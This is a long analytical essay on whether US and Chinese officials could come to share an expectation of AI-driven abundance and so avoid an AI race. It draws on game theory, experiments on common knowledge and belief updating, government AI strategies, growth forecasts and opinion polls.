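Cooperation is harder when leaders are unsure about the payoffs themselves. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) studied games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error, which economists call global games. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), they found that under certain conditions each player picks the action that is less risky in the game he observes. A leader whose estimate leaves him just undecided thinks his rival's estimate is about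 equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower than his own. He therefore puts the chance that his rival will cooperate at about 50%, and he will cooperate only if the threshold is below that.

In the example, a larger gain from mutual cooperation would by itself bring the threshold below 50% only if that gain exceeded 160, which is hard to imagine on a scale where total victory is worth 100. The threshold would also fall below 50% if the loss from betrayal dropped below 35, or if leaders valued mutual racing at less than −65. If the global-games result applies to governments, abundance alone probably can't make cooperation the less risky choice, and most of the improvement has to come from better defences or a clearer view of the dangers of racing.

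### When can talk alone prevent an arms race?

Baliga and Sjöström study a simpler decision, in which two countries each choose whether to build new weapons. Nearly every government prefers that neither country builds them, but will build if it expects the other to. A few governments would build regardless, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

A tiny number of aggressive governments can start a race. Suppose, for illustration, that a government loses 100 if it is caught without the new weapons and gains 1 if only it has them, and that the cost of building them is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 90. Only the 1.1% of governments with costs below 1 will build whatever the other side does. But a government with a cost of 2 sees a 1.1% chance of losing 100 and builds to be safe, which raises the proportion to 2.3%. That frightens others into building, and the proportion rises to 3.7%.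 Eventually every government builds, even though each reasons correctly and almost none wanted a race.

Without an enforcer, a treaty is only talk, and Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should fail in this situation. Every government wants its rival to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, so each will say whatever makes that most likely, and nobody will learn anything. Baliga and Sjöström found a solution in which talk does convey information. Peaceful governments send soft messages, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to arm against an unarmed rival. A middle group, which mainly wants to match the other side, sends harsh messages. Two harsh messages reveal that both governments would rather match each other than gain an advantage, so neither builds weapons. If one message is harsh and the other soft, both build. After two soft messages, peaceful governments hold back and accept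 a small risk that their rival is lying. If governments that build regardless are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

So conciliatory messages can work even though liars send them too. But this depends on liars being rare, and a government that trusts one suffers badly. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Britain thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he signed with no intention of complying. Nobody knows how many leaders would pursue dominance through AI whatever their rivals did. If more than a few would, the other side can learn very little from a promise to share. Talk also fails in a true prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who agrees with act65 can't rely on the model.

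Another reason words can carry information is that hostile ones have consequences. A state that feels threatened may find new allies, build up its forces or strike first. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) includes these responses in a model of crisis bargaining and finds that an adversary's words alone can change how a state sees the adversary's intentions.

### What have experiments found?

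People seem to treat common knowledge as a reason to take a chance on one another. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, 2014) reports a series of experiments on this by Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 participants. In the design described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played bakers who could work with a butcher, who made hot dogs only when the price was high enough.

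The experimenters varied how news of the price spread. In one condition, a messenger told only the baker. In another, he told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew. In a third, the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would learn of the butcher's knowledge. In the last, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. More participants took the risk of coordinating after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other conditions, even when both partners knew the price. But the bakers had no reason to suspect that the announcement was false, and the butcher had nothing to gain by ruining them.

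De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked how people recognise common knowledge when they can barely follow three levels of "she knows that he knows". In their first study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, such as neighbours who see a car crash, and rated their own confidence that one character held various beliefs about what the other knew. When the characters had witnessed the event together, the average ratings were 88 out of 100 for awareness of the event itself, 76 for a belief two levels deep and 73 for one six levels deep. Participants appear to have inferred any further level from the public event itself, much as Lewis proposed.

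They also made the opposite mistake. In a second study, 57 people watched animated videos in which two security guards each saw a student spill coffee but could not see each other. Participants should have rated the deeper beliefs near zero, but they rated them 30 to 36. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the questions, until the third noticed. Officials who have spent years discussing abundance with like-minded colleagues could easily assume that their counterparts abroad understand it too. The samples were small, and judging what a cartoon guard believes is much easier than judging what a foreign government believes.

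Research on political opinions comes closer to Drexler's problem. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley's *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019) drew on six surveys of ordinary people and elites in the United States and China. Every group underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, and people tended to assume that others thought as they did. In an experiment, support for climate policies rose after participants updated their beliefs about other people's opinions.

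Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs about what others think also changed their behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), they surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Of the men who were told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't.

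In both studies, people already held the opinions in question but misjudged whether others shared them. Correcting similar misjudgments could matter a great deal if many Chinese and American officials secretly accept the case for sharing, but if few do, an accurate survey would only confirm each side's fears. The men in Riyadh also had good reason to believe the researchers, who gained nothing from deceiving them. And a man who misjudged his neighbours risked embarrassment, while a government that misjudges its rival in an AI race could lose far more.

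### What could make understanding public between rivals?

A summit meets the first two of Lewis's conditions well. If two leaders read out the same statement together, each knows that the other has heard it, and so do their generals and publics. The third condition is harder to meet, because officials in the two capitals may draw different conclusions from the same sentence. In January 2022, the five main nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon began reminding other countries of its nuclear forces. Everyone knew that the others had heard the declaration, but this didn't settle what Russia meant by it.

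Another problem is that abundance comes in degrees. Lederman imagines two people looking at a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to her, and so on down to 100 cm. Lederman concludes that they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Other philosophers reject the argument, but forecasts do face this difficulty. Two governments could endorse a forecast of "transformative growth" while one takes the phrase to mean a thousandfold expansion and the other a decade of strong growth.

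A joint report can reduce this ambiguity by committing both sides to figures. Government delegates to the UN's climate panel approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, so each delegation sees which sentences the others accept. Repeatedly exchanging estimates should also help, at least in theory. The encyclopedia describes a proof that two people who start from the same assumptions and keep telling each other their probabilities will end up agreeing. But rival governments start from different assumptions and have reasons to skew their estimates, so a report that both can check against published data is more useful than an exchange of assurances.

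Whether people learn what others know also depends on how they are connected. Michael Chwe, who models collective action, considers four people who will each join a revolt only if at least three take part. If they are arranged in a square and each talks only to two neighbours, everyone knows that enough people are willing, but nobody knows that the others know it, so nobody revolts. If three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of the three, the three revolt. Chwe also finds that loose ties between acquaintances spread information quickly, while close-knit groups are better at producing common knowledge. Drexler's networks of analysts and advisers could therefore spread the idea of abundance to many ministries without any two governments becoming sure of what the other believes.

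Secrecy makes this outcome more likely. The other side learns nothing from a contingency plan locked in a ministry. It learns little more from track-two talks, because talks that a government can disown are poor evidence of what that government believes. If the Americans learn from an agent in Beijing that China's leaders favour sharing, they can't tell the Chinese that they know without endangering the agent, so the two sides stay in the third state of Aumann's example.

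Drexler wants to rely on evidence that doesn't require trust. He proposes open technical and strategic analysis, done with AI's help, that either government could examine, along with inspections designed to protect legitimate secrets. He also prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may doubt, while a warning describes dangers that will follow even if nobody imposes them. Two governments can check a warning about an uncontrolled race without trusting each other.

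He suggests that a power that rejects mutual security despite understanding that it is feasible reveals possible hostile intent, and that its rival would naturally arm in response. But a government that doubts the technology, or suspects a trick in the analysis, would refuse in the same way. Unless the rival knows what that government believes, it may mistake doubt for hostility and arm.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the spiral of fear can't take hold if even one country's preferences are common knowledge. A state that could prove its peaceful intentions would therefore not have to wait for its rival to do the same. To prove them, it would probably have to let foreigners see its largest AI projects and its plans for using them, which its own security services would oppose.

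## What do the United States and China now expect from advanced AI?

The United States and China can share an expectation of abundance only if each government holds it. Since mid-2025, both have published a good deal about what they expect from AI. Official strategies are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, because officials write them partly to please voters, reassure allies and warn rivals. But analysts in each capital use them to judge what the other government thinks, so they matter to Drexler's proposal even where officials don't mean what they write.

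### American officials: prosperity through victory

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by comparing AI's potential to a simultaneous industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance. In the preface, Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's official summary promises that winning the race will bring a new era of flourishing "for the American people". The reason, according to the government's *AI Action Plan* website, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits.

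The administration would share some of the gains with other countries, on conditions. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in the AGORA database of AI policies, says the United States should export everything from chips to finished applications to countries willing to join its "AI alliance". It also says the United States should deny its adversaries advanced computing power, which enables both "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". The administration therefore knew that withholding chips would limit China's economic growth as well as its weapons. The plan also calls for using location features on chips to keep them out of countries of concern, and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

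The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) comes closer to describing a joint gain. It says the American economy could grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s if the country stays on a growth path and keeps a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". It also rejects global domination as an American aim, which is in tension with the action plan's call for dominance in AI. But it would limit trade with China to non-sensitive goods, and it calls for a military balance that favours the United States and its allies, whereas Drexler's defensive stability would favour neither side.

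The growth they hope for is also small by Drexler's standards. Going from $30 trillion to $40 trillion is growth of a third, and the strategy does not attribute even that to AI. With that much growth in Drexler's two-party example, a grab for 90% of the total would beat a guaranteed even split if it succeeded more than a third of the time. An American planner who took the strategy's figure as a forecast would be even more tempted to grab than in Drexler's case of 50% growth.

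### Chinese officials: shared benefits and secure supplies

Chinese officials talk much more about sharing. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published three days after the American plan, describes AI as "an international public good" and global solidarity as the only way to realize its full potential. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Full text* (2026), Xi called AI a new engine of world growth and asked countries to cooperate on a "win-win" basis. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a fairly clear complaint about American export controls.

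His specific offers were more modest than his language. Over five years, China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional groupings and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers could be valuable to the countries that receive them, but a thousand training places a year for all developing countries is ordinary foreign aid. An American strategist would learn little from it about how China would divide a vastly larger world economy.

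At home, China's government mainly wants AI to be widely used. In its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council called for faster adoption in virtually every industry and part of society over the following decade. The policy's targets are more than 70% adoption of smart terminals by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), by the state broadcaster CGTN. It is hard to tell from these targets how much richer officials expect adoption to make the country. The only economic figure in Xi's speech was a value of at least a trillion yuan for the core industries of the smart economy, which is around 1% of China's annual output.

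China also wants a supply of AI technology that other countries can't cut off. A Chinese policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims for a "secure and reliable supply" and an industry among the world's largest. A country that fears American export controls would want a secure supply even if it had no hostile aims. But American officials who see China building its own chips can't easily tell whether it is protecting its supply or preparing to get ahead.

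The World AI Cooperation Organization combines the two aims. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil among the founders. The day after the signing, Chinese ministries issued a plan for AI cooperation. It covers eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI*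 (2026).

Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, reads the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries onto Chinese technology. She made the argument in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' reactions to the Shanghai conference. Johanna Costigan added there that Washington was not the audience for China's language about equality. If they are right, China's promises resemble the American offer to allies, since each government proposes to share AI with countries it hopes to win over. Neither government has told the other in any detail what the other would receive.

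Chinese officials seem to be moving closer to American worries about the dangers of AI. Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to the forum, found that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She doubted that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean, since "controllable" AI in Chinese policy can refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought that Beijing took the safety of the underlying models more seriously now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Both thought it too early to know whether action would follow. Lu wrote that comprehensive discussion of safety may be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests begin to overlap. That would make safety an easier subject for their official dialogue than dividing the gains from AI.

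### How far are the forecasts from a thousandfold expansion?

American officials have at least encountered the idea of explosive growth. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* collected nine studies of how AI might affect output. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to make the American economy 0.9% to 1.6% larger after ten years. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of 7% worldwide, and the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers up to 15%. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements give the highest estimate of this kind, a gain of 20% to 45% for the United States. For comparison, the council cites an estimate that the IT revolution raised American output by about 14%.

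Drexler's two-party example shows how much these differences matter. The last column of the table shows how likely an attempt to take 90% must be to succeed before it is a better choice than an even split.

| Forecast or assumption | Growth of the total | A grab pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, highest | 1.6% | 3% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, highest | 15% | 19% |
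| Aldasoro and colleagues, highest | 45% | 39% |
| Tenfold expansion | 900% | 80% |
| Thousandfold expansion | 99,900% | 92% |

The forecasts cover only AI's contribution, and ordinary growth would add to it. Even so, all eight estimates of this kind are below the 50% that Drexler uses to illustrate a world where greed is tempting. A leader who believed mainstream economists and accepted Drexler's reasoning would conclude that there was little to share compared with what could be seized. Anyone promoting the idea of abundance to officials therefore has to persuade them to set aside their own economists' forecasts.

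The council also mentions a 2001 study by the economist Robin Hanson, which modelled an economy in which machines could do every human task and found that output could grow by 45% a year. At that rate, output would grow a thousandfold in about 19 years. The other eight studies assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The council notes that five leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, intend to build systems that could do much more. It calls the consequences an important topic for further study but places them outside the scope of its own analysis.

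The council argues that recent events seem to rule out the lowest estimates, because investment in AI raised output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it turns out to be useless, and the low estimates mainly concern AI's effect on productivity.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters with good records for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and asked them directly about faster AI progress. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and still expected growth in the low single digits if AI advanced rapidly. An economy growing at 2.5% a year would take about 280 years to expand a thousandfold.

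Some AI researchers consider much faster growth possible. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether AI could raise economic growth roughly tenfold, to about 30% a year. They found this plausible if AI could replace human workers across the economy, because the workforce could then grow as fast as people could build computers and machines. The added output would pay for more AI, which would produce more output. At 30% a year, the economy would grow a thousandfold in about 26 years. But they were not highly confident, since regulation, scarce materials or a few tasks that only humans can do might slow growth.

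The disagreement is mainly about those last few tasks. If AI does 95% of the work in building a power station but people must do the rest, the number of available people still limits how many power stations get built. An economist who expects such bottlenecks to last will forecast a larger version of the computer revolution, while someone who expects machines to do every task will forecast something close to Drexler's world. A government can prepare for both outcomes without settling the question, but only if it thinks the second is worth planning for.

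Officials also have to consider who would receive the growth. The council's title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest, and the council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It notes that growth from AI may matter especially to China, whose economy has slowed. Chinese officials know that Britain's industrial lead helped it defeat China in the Opium Wars, which gives them reason to doubt that a power with a large lead would share abundance merely because it was plentiful.

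### Who expects to benefit?

Most Americans don't expect abundance from AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 American AI experts between August and October of that year. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Similarly, 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Pew chose its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so many of them had careers that depended on the technology.

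The public has not become much more enthusiastic since. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. If a president justified a deal with China by promising that AI would make both countries rich, many people would not expect to get any of the money.

Researchers' optimism is also less settled than Pew's figures suggest. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who holds both views could support a deal out of hope or fear, and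 the number of optimists doesn't show which would motivate them.

In the spring of 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese participants were more urban, educated and connected to the internet than the country as a whole, and people who live under a government that promotes AI may hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. The 44-point gap is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely. However, liking AI products does not imply a view about how China and the United States should divide the world's wealth.

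Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI and also want caution. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Of these, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The question about rules did not include the possibility that China might overtake the United States in the meantime, so the answers may overstate how much delay people would accept. Still, they suggest that most voters would not object in principle if a politician proposed slowing down.

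None of these polls asked whether one country's gain from AI must be the other's loss. Research on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense, comes closer to that question. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva, 2023) surveyed about 20,400 people in the United States about relations between ethnic groups, between citizens and immigrants, between income groups and between trading countries. People who saw one of these relations as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, so someone who thinks China must lose for America to gain may be expressing a general outlook rather than a considered opinion about China.

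Zero-sum thinking appeared in both parties, though Democrats were slightly more zero-sum than Republicans on average. Zero-sum thinkers tended to support both redistribution to the poor and tighter limits on immigration. People were less inclined to think this way if their parents and grandparents had risen economically or their ancestors had immigrated, and more inclined if their ancestors had been enslaved. Younger Americans were more zero-sum than older ones. In international data, people who had grown up during fast economic growth were less zero-sum.

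That last result gives Drexler some support, since people who have experienced growth seem readier to believe that everyone can gain. But it also suggests that people form this belief slowly, through experience, whereas the leaders he hopes to persuade would have to adopt it before the growth arrives. The pattern is also a poor guide to individuals. Trump, for example, grew up during the post-war boom but has complained for decades that America's trading partners are winning at its expense. The researchers surveyed residents of the United States, not officials, and the heads of China's security services may not think like their fellow citizens.

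### Is there really a race?

If many of the fears behind the race are mistaken, correcting them might do more good than any forecast of abundance. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes caution look like surrender, crowds out discussion of what AI is for, and can persuade other countries to start racing. They treated an actual race, and somebody winning it, as additional risks.

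Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little good evidence of a Chinese national sprint to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world, and that Americans who acted on this story could bring about the contest they feared. For example, American officials restrict China's access to chips because they think it is racing, China responds by spending heavily on its own chips, and the officials take the spending as proof that they were right. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, fear can likewise produce a race that neither side wants.

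The AI Plus policy fits his account fairly well. A government that expected a single breakthrough to decide everything would be unlikely to make the spread of smart terminals one of its main targets. But the policy dates from August 2025, and Chinese models have since moved closer to the frontier. Public documents would also be very unlikely to mention a secret superintelligence project, so the lack of any mention is weaker evidence than it would be on a subject that governments discuss openly.

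Evidence of a broader rivalry is stronger. Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that both governments have made AI leadership a strategic imperative, and that leading companies in both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence. The White House addressed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), on the use of AI in national security, to the secretaries of war and energy and the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others. Each country has also used its control of supplies against the other. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. China accounts for 98% of the world's gallium and 90% of rare-earth processing, according to CSIS, and it imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute before rolling them back.

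Both accounts can be right, because a state can compete hard over chips, weapons and markets without expecting a final winner. Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi, also at RAND, predict in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) that AI will become "a potent new sorting mechanism in geopolitics", perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. On that view, a country's power would depend on how well it applied AI to thousands of ordinary tasks. A government that fell six months behind in building the best model would have time to recover and much less reason to skip safety tests.

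I think Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the evidence for a state-led Chinese sprint is thin, and his critics are right that the military rivalry would continue even if everyone agreed with him. In a paper for CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen offer a way to accept both points. They argue that a Chinese lead in AI would matter to American security only if it were large enough to threaten the United States itself, and that nuclear deterrence makes such a threat unlikely. Their argument is much weaker if AI could find the submarines or disable the missiles that deterrence depends on, and neither government can be sure it won't.

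Correcting the belief that China is sprinting towards advanced AI would not help with every leader. A leader racing only out of fear would have good reason to slow down after learning that China had no crash programme. But one who wanted dominance for its own sake might decide that the race would be easier to win.

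## Can information or visions of the future change policymakers' views?

Because abundance has not arrived, a leader who expects ordinary growth would have to change his mind based on a forecast. Nobody can run a controlled trial on presidents, but economists have run trials on mayors and aid officials, and psychologists have studied how ordinary people respond to the prospect of shared gains or a better society. Many of these researchers measured only what participants said afterwards. A few also measured what participants did, which matters more in an AI race.

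### What officials do with evidence

The most encouraging evidence comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They then saw the result of a trial from the United States, Jamaica or Colombia and estimated again. On average, they gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier belief and one-third to the trial. They gave larger trials more weight, as they should. They were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 for the information. However, 28% did not change their estimates, although the answer scale was too coarse to record small changes.

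Suppose an American official expects growth of 2.5% a year, like the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and reads a report that predicts 30%. If she gave the report as much weight as the Brazilian officials gave a trial, she would expect about 12%. At that rate, the economy would take about 60 years to grow a thousandfold, instead of 280. That would be a large change in her view, but abundance would still be further away than any government plans for. A second report would probably move her less, since the Brazilian officials gave the second trial they saw 30% less weight than the first.

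In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Trials had found that such letters persuade more people to pay. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had made a mayor about 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters, compared with 32% use in the control group. The estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.3 points), so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. Being invited raised use of the letters by only about four points, because only 38% of the invited mayors came.

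The mayors who attended still had more accurate beliefs about the letters long afterwards, and so did their tax officials. The information had apparently spread inside town halls, much as Drexler hopes an understanding of abundant futures will spread inside ministries.

However, the mayors had an easy decision. Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without anyone else's agreement, and they bring in money even if the neighbouring town does nothing. A leader who slows an AI programme gives something up before seeing any benefit, and may lose badly if the rival keeps going. Hjort and colleagues warn that changed beliefs may not lead so readily to policies that are expensive or politically sensitive. The researchers could also show the mayors what the letters had done elsewhere, but there is no example of an economy that has grown a thousandfold to show a president.

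Better information sometimes doesn't change opinions. Adam Thal, a political scientist whose work the Niskanen Center has summarised, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, but correcting the mistake did little to change their views.

Any honest forecast of abundance would also be very uncertain, and officials seem to handle uncertainty poorly. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw randomly varied results, and then revised their probabilities. They revised more when results were better than expected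 than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to the margin of error. The paper estimates that someone who updates this way would, after seeing results from six typical studies, think a programme about 9% more effective than an ideal reasoner would, and expect the true effect to lie in a range 31% too narrow.

The evidence that officials prefer good news is weaker than the evidence that they neglect uncertainty. Hjort and colleagues looked for this preference among Brazilian officials and found no sign of it. Vivalt and Coville's measurements were also noisy, with only 55% of responses falling anywhere between ignoring the new result and adopting it completely. Even if officials favour good news, a defence planner may not welcome a forecast that China's economy could grow a thousandfold. Neglect of uncertainty could cause more trouble, because an official who accepted such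 a forecast might be more confident in it than the people who made it.

In a test closer to real decisions, Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choices. When participants saw estimates for cash transfers that were one percentage point higher, they gave cash transfers 7 percentage points more of the fund. When the margins of error were wider, they gave cash transfers 8 points less and apparently moved most of the difference to research. Officials who treated abundance the same way would fund more studies of it before changing any policy, and Drexler initially asks for little more than such studies.

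### Can ordinary people stand in for officials?

Researchers find it much easier to recruit ordinary people than officials, so most experiments on AI and on imagined futures use the public. To see whether this matters, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 treatments in experiments run on both groups. He found no significant difference 88% of the time, according to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). He also attributed many differences in political attitudes between elites and the public to the kinds of people who become elites, not to their expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) said more bluntly that elites argue from their class and demographic biases.

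Guntermann and Lenz repeated the analysis and noticed that the public and elites could look alike because both ignored most of the messages. After they removed placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 28 of the remaining 139 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. Among the treatments that had moved elites, the public responded differently 63% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because effects in a small sample of elites tend to reach significance when chance has inflated them. But experiments on the public are still only a rough guide to how officials would respond, and most brief messages seem to have little effect on either group.

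Elites also misjudge public opinion. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites with surveys of the public and found that elites overestimated how isolationist voters were. An adviser who liked the idea of sharing abundance might therefore drop it because they wrongly expected the public to object.

### Messages about an AI race

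The experiment closest to Drexler's subject is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All participants read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some read nothing else, while the others also read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of a race, or an appeal to humanity's common interest. Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

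Only the warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by about 27%, a modest change because average agreement was already weak. It did not significantly increase support for cooperation, and the appeal to common humanity changed little. This suggests fear may work better than idealism, but none of the messages described how much each country could gain. A promise of great wealth for both countries might have worked better than an appeal to humanity, or seemed even less believable.

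Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people evidently saw no conflict between cooperating with China and building more military AI. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because a campaign could persuade Americans to favor cooperation without making them less willing to race.

For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained much more worried about the present harms. This offers some hope that officials could hear about abundance and still take the dangers seriously.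 But Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about relations with China, and a country can benefit from AI without its rival benefiting too.

No published experiment appears to have tested a message about abundance on officials. The experiments with officials dealt with familiar policies, and the AI experiments involved members of the public, not the people who would negotiate with China. Combining their results means assuming that officials would treat an extraordinary forecast much as they treat a study of tax letters, which seems unlikely.

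### Why people doubt that both sides can win

Drexler's message also has to overcome people's tendency to doubt that exchanges benefit both sides. For *Win–Win Denial* (2022), Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil asked people whether each party to simple purchases and swaps was better or worse off afterwards. Across the experiments, participants often said that one or both parties had not benefited, and they were especially doubtful about buyers. Economists would normally say that both parties were better off, since neither had to trade.

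The researchers attribute this partly to people confusing wealth with money. The seller seems to have won because he ends up with more cash, while the buyer seems to have lost even though he got something he wanted more than the money. Participants also tended to forget that people have reasons for trading. They were less likely to deny the benefits of a trade when its description gave a reason for it, even a trivial one.

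An AI agreement could easily produce the same mistake. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres makes a visible concession, while the wealth it gets in return lies years away, and opponents will point to the inspectors. But the remedy in the experiments took little effort. Negotiators could explain in plain terms why each country would want the deal, and some people who had assumed it was a trick might reconsider.

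But the explanation may be much less convincing if it comes from the rival. In a 1980s experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a proposal for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Among those told that it came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

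The pedestrians had some reason to react as they did, since a rival's enthusiasm for a deal is some evidence that the deal favours the rival. But the experiment shows how much people's opinion of an idea can depend on its source. If Xi Jinping endorsed Drexler's account of abundance first, American officials might well trust it less. Proposals that independent analysts publish before either government adopts them should have a better chance of being accepted, unless one side comes to see the analysts as working for the other.

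### Imagining a better society

Someone who believes that abundance is possible may still not want to work towards it. *Collective Futures* (Bain et al., 2013) reports eight studies, with 595 participants, on what makes an imagined future motivating. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as successful action on climate change, the legalisation of marijuana or an increase in the power of a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in features such as crime, inequality, technology and the character of its people, and reported whether they would support the change now.

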